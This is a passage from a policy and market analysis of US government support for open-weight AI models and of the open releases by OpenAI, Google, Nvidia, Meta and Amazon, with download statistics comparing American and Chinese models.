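A leading AI firm's safety rules limit how strong an open model it can publish, and its profits often give it little reason to publish one. The US government could encourage releases by paying for open models, buying services built on them or reducing the legal risks. So far it has mostly praised open models and declined to restrict them. It has spent little, and it neither requires nor pays leading firms to release open models.

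### The NTIA report of 2024

The US government at first treated open models as a danger to study. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on the risks of publishing the weights of the most capable models. The main fear was that people would use these models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

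In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to evaluate and monitor open models and not to restrict their release, according to *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024) by Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. It based this advice on marginal risk, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and left room for restrictions if evidence of danger built up. Venzke welcomed the advice, partly because openness lets outsiders test models for discrimination in hiring and housing. He also noted that the Federal Trade Commission had warned about companies that use temporary or partial openness to consolidate their power.

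The report came with no new programme or funding, but it mattered because advice to restrict open weights could have led to export controls or licensing requirements. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his administration kept the tolerant position on open weights and soon became more enthusiastic about them.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with a short section on why it wanted open-source and open-weight models. It argued that start-ups can build on an open model without depending on the owner of a closed one, that businesses and public bodies can use one without sending confidential data to a supplier, and that academics need the weights, and often the training data, for rigorous experiments. It also thought that open models could become global standards in parts of business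 and research, so the leading ones should be American and reflect American values.

Only the argument about global standards depends on the models being American. A hospital can keep its records private with Qwen as easily as with gpt-oss, and a professor can experiment on either.

The White House left the decision to publish a model with its developer and promised only a supportive environment. It recommended five actions:

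- Help create a financial market for computing power. Cloud companies often want long contracts that universities and start-ups can't afford. Spot and forward markets, like those for oil, might let them buy a lot of computing for a short time.
- Persuade technology companies to contribute more computing, models and data to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs for researchers.
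- Set up a lasting organisation to operate that scheme.
- Write a new national plan for AI research, under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).
- Have NTIA bring companies and others together to get small and medium-sized businesses using open models.

These actions would mainly help people who build on open models and developers who are short of computing power. OpenAI and Google already have plenty without a research scheme. The plan gave them no money, but it did give them a political reason to release an open model, since doing so would please the White House.

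### What the government paid for

The clearest example of government spending on open models came on 14 August 2025, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research laboratory in Seattle. The money, $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, is to be spent over five years on fully open models for scientific research. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, so its models are much more open than gpt-oss.

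At $2 per chip-hour, the $152 million award would buy the computing for about 36 training runs the size of gpt-oss-120b's. But it also has to cover staff, failed experiments and the laboratory's other expenses for five years. Altman said the research behind gpt-oss cost billions of dollars. NSF can't review a grant this large in three weeks, so it must have started work on the award before the Action Plan appeared. Ai2 had been publishing open language models since early 2024.

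NSF also continued the computing pilot and invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for it. This support helps academics more than companies that want to train a competitor to Qwen. In November 2026 two House committee chairs were still asking the administration to give American developers of open models more access to computing.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. The Commerce Department began the programme that October. The packages don't have to include an open model, so the programme could as easily help OpenAI sell access to a closed one, and a foreign government that buys an American data centre can also run Qwen in it.

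The government has given American open models some useful publicity. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. That result might well matter to a company choosing between free models.

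### The industry letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, companies that relied on open models feared new restrictions. The White House had accused a Chinese start-up of copying an American laboratory's model, and a sanctions bill was advancing in Congress, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 start-ups, saying that companies that couldn't afford the leading firms' prices needed access to foreign open models to stay in business.

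Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies had taken a shared position against researchers, start-ups and other supporters of open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said more scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

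Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Nvidia's site. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked officials not to confuse distillation with theft, noting that developers routinely use it to improve their own models. They wanted targeted legal remedies for cases where somebody unlawfully extracts value from a closed model, rather than a ban on the technique.

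OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026).

OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it changed its mind. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, and it never mentions China. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that runs on other people's models, so cheap open models are good for their business in the way Spolsky described. By signing, OpenAI gained some goodwill and avoided standing alone with Anthropic. The letter still allowed it to ask for action against Chinese distillation.

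Of the letter's requests, the administration has mainly met the one for fewer restrictions, which required no spending.

### An exemption from safety vetting

Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic AI risks on 2 June 2026, and his officials then drew up a framework for voluntary checks on whether advanced models pose cybersecurity dangers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would cover the top models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models. Reuters also reported that the administration had told leading developers about the exemption for open-weight models over the summer, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

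The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. The exemption therefore rests on private assurances, and officials could change it without much explanation.

The exemption removes one possible delay to a successor to gpt-oss, but OpenAI's own rule against publishing a model rated High probably restricts the company more than a voluntary government check would. The exemption does more for small developers, which have fewer staff to deal with officials, and for developers without such a rule.

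A critic writing in Tech Policy Press argued that any good reason for the government to check closed models also applies to open ones. A government tester could strip an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would address the usual objection that checks are pointless because people can remove those safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Checking before release also matters more for an open model than a closed one because nobody can withdraw an open model.

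The exemption made more sense when open models were clearly weaker. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A voluntary American check would not have stopped Zhipu, but it might have caught an American model of similar strength if the framework had covered open models.

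Other parts of the White House seemed less interested in open models. The national security technology strategy it published that August lists 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. Its 24 pages mention cryptocurrency and brain-computer interfaces but not open weights, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). OSTP said the lists weren't comprehensive and still had to produce a separate plan for AI, so the omission may not mean much.

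### Proposals in Congress

Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152; PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026) on 27 August 2026. Five days later, a House subcommittee approved it and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. It does not seem to have gone further by the start of December.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models by identifying what stops people from adopting them, working with companies and start-ups, and developing policies to help them compete. The Action Plan gave NTIA a similar task, but the bill would make it a legal duty. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial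 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard.

Evans's summary of the bill mentions no grants or computing time for developers (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The summary defines a qualified model as one that Americans develop and make available, and excludes models from adversary nations or companies they control. It does not make clear whether an American company's derivative of a Chinese model would qualify. This could matter a great deal, because the Manhattan Institute says some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models.

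The most ambitious proposal came on 20 November from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Their committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open models. As part of the inquiry, they examined whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees concluded that the United States had no open model that competed at the price and performance buyers wanted.

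The committees made 12 recommendations, the first group under the heading "Build the American Alternative". *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes the main one, a national initiative with four parts. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access to American frontier models for training", and federal agencies would buy enough to give the models a dependable first market. They also suggested a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

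Federal agencies could give developers some income from open models by paying them for adaptation and support. The government has moved slowly on this. In September 2025 it cleared Llama for use across federal agencies, but the arrangement brought Meta no revenue because Llama was free.

The provision on access to frontier models would hurt the leading firms much more. American developers could train on the outputs of the best closed models, which the firms' terms of service now generally forbid when the result would compete with them. Tom Uren joked about how strongly lobbyists at OpenAI and Anthropic would object. A stronger American open model would cut the leading firms' profits as much as a Chinese one.

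The committees' report gives these recommendations about one page. It devotes more space to tracking and restricting Chinese models, and proposes banning them from federal systems and contract work, which would go further than an existing order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies. The administration is also considering a rule that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

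Garbarino and Moolenaar will soon lose the power to act on their recommendations. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and will take over the committees in January. Evans's bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends. Democrats may well take up AI, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but it is unclear whether Democrats will want to promote open models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was already urging lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

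The White House has continued to voice support for open models. On 24 November an official told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy". The day before, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after he resigned over a scandal. People familiar with the matter said that Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened for him partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models. That was a serious effort to help one company's leader, but it gave developers no new reason to publish weights.

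### Whether encouragement caused any release

OpenAI announced gpt-oss almost four months before the White House published the Action Plan, so the plan did not prompt OpenAI to release the model. By the time the plan came out, OpenAI had already postponed the launch for more safety tests.

OpenAI may still have expected the White House to approve of the release. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and OpenAI and other companies sent in proposals in March, so the companies may also have influenced the government. The government's support probably made the release more useful to OpenAI politically, since OpenAI cited the plan when it presented gpt-oss to governments. There is no sign that the support changed the model's size, quality or licence.

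An effect on Gemma 4 is harder to rule out because the model came out more than eight months after the plan, but competition from Qwen is enough to explain its looser licence.

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI still had not published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss, despite the Action Plan, an exemption from vetting and its own signature on the industry letter. Anthropic had not published any weights. If official encouragement mattered much to the leading firms, 16 months should have been long enough to see its effect.

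Government encouragement may have had more effect on Ai2, which received money, and on companies that gain from cheap models, such as Nvidia. Leaving open models unrestricted also helped everyone who publishes them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Antitrust protection in return for open models

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed an antitrust safe harbor in *New Policy Memo*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. Congress would legally protect leading laboratories that cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their models. In return, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

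AI company leaders do want antitrust protection. Lawyers at AI companies often won't let researchers share security information with competitors because antitrust law is unclear, according to Just Security. Federal guidelines used to describe which kinds of collaboration were safe, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss limits on the pace of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, as Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. An agreement to slow down is legally risky because a court could treat it as competitors restricting output, and existing safe harbors give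 only partial protection, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

The worked example gives a rough idea of whether the trade would be worthwhile. In it, a leader earns a quarter of the difference in quality between its flagship and the best free model. If next year's flagship has a quality of 1.3 and rivals who distil American models publish a free one at 0.9, the leader earns 0.10. If the laboratories cooperate and make distillation harder, rivals might reach only 0.7, and the leader would earn 0.15.

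The safe harbor also requires a release that is better than the rivals' models, say by 0.1.

| Case | Best rival free model | Leader's open model | Leader's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 0.90 | None | 0.10 |
| Safe harbor with no conditions | 0.70 | None | 0.15 |
| The trade, if cooperation slows rivals a lot | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| The trade, if cooperation slows rivals a little | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.0875 |

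The leader gains from the trade only if cooperation holds rivals back by more than the lead its open model needs over them. This leaves out what the leader might earn from free users, but also the risk that rivals distil the open model to improve their own, which would no longer require fraudulent accounts.

The trade would also need several leading labs to join at about the same time. An open model from one lab would lower the maximum price the others could charge, whether or not they had joined. Once two or three labs had published models of similar quality, the rest could match them at little extra cost and gain the legal protection. But each would prefer that another lab go first.

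A waiver for slowing development would be worth less commercially than one for stopping distillation. If the leading firms agree to slow their flagship models while Chinese developers keep improving, their profitable lead would shrink, and scheduled open releases would shrink it further. Amodei and Altman may accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the release requirement would make them give up more. The government's bargaining position could also weaken if antitrust agencies issue new guidelines that protect safety work without conditions, since that would already give the laboratories some of what they want.

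Gupta, Fuller and Speer admit that only a narrow range of releases would work. A release has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish and unlikely to give away a leading firm's intellectual property. It may be impossible for very large models to meet all three conditions, because OpenAI's 2025 rule would keep any new open model weaker than the best Chinese ones. To meet them, OpenAI would have to relax the rule, or the leading firms would have to get better at removing dangerous abilities.

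*Position* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, argues for requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their largest models so that outsiders can study them. Like gpt-oss and Gemma, these models would be good for their size but much weaker than Kimi K3 on long tasks. Leading firms would probably agree to these releases most readily because they would put little pressure on the prices of flagship models.

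The release schedule may be the most useful part of the proposal. Gupta, Fuller and Speer say developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan for the next one. A company that built a product on gpt-oss in August 2025 still doesn't know whether OpenAI will release a successor.

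## Open models from Nvidia, Meta and Amazon

In October 2026 Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters, and on 1 December Amazon published one with 1.1 trillion. Both are several times larger than any gpt-oss or Gemma model. Nvidia has been publishing open models for years and promises a stronger family in 2027. None of these three companies depends on selling access to a flagship model.

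In the worked example, OpenAI loses revenue whenever the best free model improves. A company with no flagship model to sell avoids that loss, and it gains if people who use its free model buy something else from it. A strong free model from Amazon hurts OpenAI as much as one from Moonshot, and perhaps more, because it also appeals to customers who refuse to run Chinese models.

### Nvidia

Nvidia calls its open language models Nemotron and publishes much of their training data and code along with the weights. It sells chips, so free models can raise demand for its main product. In the worked example, a rival's free model more than halves the leader's revenue but doubles the number of people who use AI and need computing power. The real increase in demand is smaller, since many free models run on hardware people already own, but it explains why the same release can hurt OpenAI and help Nvidia.

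McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* (2026) similarly argues that new competitors' models encourage developers to build more applications, which need more chips and servers. Forrester analyst Charlie Dai expects AI agents to create "durable compute demand", according to ITPro's *Nvidia targets open source interoperability with new model coalitions, agentic frameworks* (2026).

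In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition to build larger open models with other companies. NVIDIA (2026) named eight founding members, including the French developer Mistral, the coding company Cursor, the search company Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Nvidia and Mistral agreed to develop a base model on Nvidia's cloud service, and the other members would help with its later training. Cursor, for example, would supply test data and explain what a coding assistant needs from a model, and LangChain would work on making agents use tools reliably.

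The members get a strong model without paying the full cost of training it. Nvidia gets their expertise and a group of companies whose products will run well on its chips from the start.

The coalition has been slow to produce a model. In December Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the family that the joint work feeds into, would arrive in early 2027, about a year after the coalition began. Nvidia says the model will generate tokens five times faster, with "frontier accuracy" on agentic tasks, which involve many steps with little supervision. Two more models, Ultra and Lightning, are to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* notes that nobody can check the accuracy until the models come out.

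Until then Nvidia's best open model is Nemotron 3 Ultra, planned at about 500 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together* reports a claim that it has five times better throughput, which again concerns speed. Nemotron 3 Ultra probably trails the best Chinese models by a clear margin. Meta and Amazon have each since claimed to have the best American open model, but in Amazon's own tests its model was only about level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

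Nvidia could publish the strongest model it can train, but it has two reasons not to try too hard. A strong Nemotron would undercut the prices of some of Nvidia's largest customers, whose profits help to pay for its chips. Nvidia also gains when another developer's open model succeeds, as long as people run it on Nvidia hardware, so it doesn't need Nemotron to beat Kimi. If Chinese open models become dominant, Nvidia's best protection is to keep them running on its chips. Export controls make this harder, because Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia hardware have a strong reason to adapt their models to Chinese hardware.

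Those controls may be making Nvidia more interested in open models. Tom's Hardware reports that chip rental prices at some cloud companies have fallen by up to 40%, perhaps temporarily, as Chinese laboratories find it harder to lease chips abroad. If Nvidia sells less to those cloud companies, it could recover some of the loss by persuading ordinary businesses to buy their own machines and run Nemotron on them.

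### Meta

Meta originally gave its models away because it had no good way to sell them. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*, published when Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, explained that Meta, unlike Microsoft and Google, couldn't sell AI through a cloud business. Meta hoped instead that other companies would build on Llama, giving Meta the kind of influence Google has over phones through Android. Zuckerberg also complained that Apple's fees and rules had held Meta back for years, and he didn't want to depend on another company's platform again.

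After Llama fell behind, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. On 10 August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse models. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers cut the memory the model needs from about 55 GB to under 20 GB, so it fits on one consumer graphics card. Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, which the programmer Willison welcomed in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

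Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words the same day. Entrepreneur India's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Meta’s Muse Glimmer AI Model* quotes him objecting to the idea that AI is so dangerous that the only safe course is "an extreme concentration of power". He also criticised American restrictions that he said helped foreign laboratories. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), he set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied for help against distillation.

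Distillation is a commercial issue as well as one of principle. A firm that earns little from its models loses little when others copy them, and Meta may gain from being free to distill other firms' models.

Meta promised in August to open the weights of Muse Spark within weeks, and released Muse Spark Open nine weeks later, on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date", and Meta claimed that it matched the leading Chinese models and sometimes beat them, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

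Apple helped Meta make Muse Spark Open run on two linked Mac Studio desktops, despite Zuckerberg's complaints about Apple. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) puts their combined memory at up to 1 TB. The weights would take up about 1.6 TB at 16 bits each, so this version must be compressed. Mint also lists more than half a dozen companies that sell access to the model. Apple and these hosts earn money from it directly, while Meta gets influence, improvements from outside developers and an easier time recruiting researchers, none of which it can quantify.

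Three days before the release, Meta had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The timing resembled that of gpt-oss and Gemma 3. Zuckerberg's argument against concentrated power applies to Wonder too, but Meta is keeping it closed.

Meta loses little by publishing a very large model as long as it has a better one. It released the open version of Spark only six months after the first closed version, a much shorter lag than Gemma 4's. Meta may become more cautious if Wonder starts to earn substantial revenue, because every open release would then cut into its own sales.

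### Amazon

Amazon made money from other companies' open models long before it published one. It has sold access to gpt-oss since the day OpenAI released it, and claimed in *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* that the larger model gave twice as much performance per dollar as OpenAI's comparable o4 model. Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, also offers several Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

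Customers wanted an American alternative to Chinese open models. In July 2026 Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies were shifting towards cheaper open models. The strongest of these came from China, and Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on advanced AI, said customers worried about security, new regulations and losing access, according to ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. They had some reason to worry, because in November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open models in sensitive systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards, as Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports.

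Amazon released Ergo, a text-only mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion active parameters, for programming and agentic work. Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run* (2026) says Amazon built the training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months. Most of the training ran on graphics chips, and the later stages ran partly on Trainium, an accelerator Amazon designs.

Amazon uses its own licence for Ergo. It lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, including in commercial products, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The licence is closer to the old Gemma terms than to the Apache licence that OpenAI, Google and Meta now use for some or all of their open models.

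Amazon tested Ergo on software tasks that came from its own businesses and had been kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65.4, against 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.3 for Zhipu's GLM 5.3. The best closed models scored far higher, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8, according to etailment's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which are from the previous generation.

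These results probably overstate Ergo's ability. Amazon chose the tasks, and a model trained by Amazon's engineers may suit Amazon's way of writing software even if it has never seen the test questions. On public tests the order is less clear. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three of them, including DeepSWE (77.9% to 74.2%), according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Before the later stages of training, the two models were almost equally good at predicting unseen code. Amazon also says Ergo ranks first among American open models on all seven coding tests it reported. Overall, Amazon seems to have roughly caught up with the best Chinese open model for programming.

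Amazon has a clearer advantage in speed. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Matt Wood, Amazon Web Services' chief AI and technology officer, said in ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) that Amazon developed the model together with its Trainium chips and put much of the effort into making it cheap and quick to run. Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo.

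Competition from other hosts limits what Amazon can charge for Ergo, so Amazon gains most if its chips run the model faster or more cheaply than anyone else's. Ron Diamant, a vice-president in the chips division, told reporters that Amazon had seen "a miss in the market", and Jeff Bezos said at the launch that people were "sleeping on" the company's chip business, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026).

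The model's size also helps Amazon, because a cloud company gains less from a model that fits on a laptop. Even the compressed version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's large data-centre chips, so most companies that want to use it will rent the chips, and many of those companies are already Amazon customers.

Amazon has something to lose from Ergo, because a cheap Ergo lowers what Anthropic can charge, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models on Bedrock. Amazon seems to have decided that customers who wanted open weights were leaving closed models anyway.

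### Which firms can keep publishing

| Firm | Largest recent open model | Parameters | What a free model helps it sell | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 117 billion | Infrastructure deals with governments | Its main income, from ChatGPT and its API |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 31 billion | Cloud computing, Android phones | Gemini sales |
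| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | About 500 billion | Chips | Chip orders from the leaders, indirectly |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | 816 billion | Nothing directly | Future sales of its closed models |
| Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | Cloud computing, Trainium chips | Sales of Anthropic's models and the value of its stake |

OpenAI has less to sell alongside a free model than Google, Nvidia or Amazon. It planned to include gpt-oss in OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping friendly governments build AI infrastructure, but that business is small compared with its sales of closed models. Google rents out computing power and designs its own chips, as Amazon does, so it could profit from a very large Gemma. But it also has Gemini to protect, and so far that seems to have mattered more.

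Falling token prices are bad for firms that sell tokens and good for firms that supply the machines. Between early January and mid-November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). The average price of a token therefore fell by 83%. Demand for machines must have grown much less than 44-fold, though, since part of the fall in price comes from smaller models and faster chips. The figures cover both open and closed models.

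The firm that pays for the training may not be the one that profits. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint told CNBC that open models may steer work towards a company's cloud and hardware, but that lasting revenue from them remains uncertain. Amazon and Nvidia each bear the whole cost of training but share the benefit with competitors, because any cloud company can host Ergo and every chip maker gains a little from Nemotron. Each therefore has a continuing incentive to let another company publish the next model.

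Amazon and Meta have been able to publish strong models partly because they set different safety limits on releases than OpenAI does. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's tasks, and GPT-5.5 is newer than the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the rule it applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI would probably have had to keep a model as good at programming as Ergo closed. Amazon published Ergo, and Meta said Muse Spark Open had extra safety training and met the release criteria in Meta's own framework. The firms' ability to publish such models could change quickly if investigators trace a serious attack to one of them.

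Nvidia is the most likely of the five to keep publishing open models. It has a long record of open releases, it has named its next three models, and its reason for giving them away will last as long as it sells chips. Its models may not be the best available, though. Amazon has shown that it can train a stronger model, but Ergo is a single release, and Amazon hasn't promised to publish the weights of the larger models it plans to train. Meta has made the boldest releases relative to its own flagship, but it is the hardest to rely on because it closed its best models and partly reopened them within six months.

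## Whether developers chose the American open models

Developers adopted gpt-oss quickly. By May 2026 its two versions were the most downloaded open language models with more than 10 billion parameters. Google has also claimed a surge in adoption of Gemma 4. But Chinese models' share of downloads, derivatives and hosted tokens kept rising after gpt-oss came out, and Gemma 4 doesn't seem to have slowed Qwen.

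### What each measure counts

Hugging Face download figures count requests for files, not use, and they cover many kinds of AI model. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that text-generating models made up only 17.6% of the downloads in its sample, less than models that compare, sort or search through text. Google's download total therefore includes a lot besides Gemma. Lambert and Brand avoid this problem by tracking only language models released after ChatGPT, though automated software tests still inflate their figures, particularly for small models.

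Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had made up 41% of the past year's downloads, while *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using data from the same site, gives China 17.1%. The lower share is probably calculated from a larger total that includes models from individuals and groups with no clear nationality, which account for about half of all downloads.

Derivative counts are harder to inflate by accident, since somebody has to adapt a model, upload the result and tag it with the name of the original. But the totals depend on which models are included. In March Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Lambert and Brand leave out copies repackaged for home computers and anything with five or fewer downloads. None of these counts include the adapted models that companies keep private, which are often the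 ones that earn money.

Token counts come closest to measuring work done, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to compare and switch models. They probably care more about price than a bank with a yearly Microsoft contract does.

Nobody counts the tokens that people and companies generate on their own machines. This matters a great deal for gpt-oss-20b and the smaller Gemmas, which run on laptops. Many laptop users get their copies from Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in compressed form, and those downloads don't count toward the total for the original developer's files. According to Constellation Research, which quotes Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site.

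### gpt-oss

Lambert and Brand counted 79 million downloads of OpenAI's open models by late March 2026, less than eight months after the gpt-oss release. By 23 May the two gpt-oss models had reached 106 million, 68.3 million for the smaller and 37.8 million for the larger. That is roughly 14 million a month in the spring, up from an average of about 10 million before then. OpenAI's handful of open models was getting more downloads each month than all of Mistral's models combined.

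Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May. The table gives the leading American and Chinese model in each class.

| Parameters | Leading American model | Downloads | Leading Chinese model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 billion | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5 million | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million |
| 1 to 5 billion | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 68.6 million | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 million |
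| 7 to 9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 million | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 million |
| 10 to 50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6 million |
| 50 to 100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 million | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3 million |
| 100 to 250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million | Qwen3-235B | 4.4 million |
| More than 250 billion | DeepSeek's nearest rival, Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 million | DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 million |

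The most downloaded model is American in four of the seven size classes. Two of the four are Llama models from 2024, which have had nearly two years to accumulate downloads. gpt-oss took the other two in less than ten months. But comparing individual models understates Qwen's popularity, because Alibaba's downloads are spread over so many models. In the class from 1 to 5 billion parameters, seven of the top ten are Qwen models, with 681 million downloads combined, more than six times the total for gpt-oss.

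A comparison that adjusts for age and size also favours gpt-oss. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model in the same size class at the same age. gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 a week after release and 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super began at 17.0 and fell to 11.0 by day 60, while M2.1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, fell from 4.2 to 0.8 in 90 days. The tenth-ranked model is easy to beat in gpt-oss-120b's size class because few developers publish models of that size, but its steady lead is impressive for a model that OpenAI never replaced.

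gpt-oss seems to be weaker in derivatives. Lambert and Brand write that Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek share most of the new derivatives that Qwen doesn't get, and they don't mention OpenAI. People evidently run gpt-oss more than they adapt it. The lack of a base version probably puts some of them off, and the heavily compressed weights make further training more awkward.

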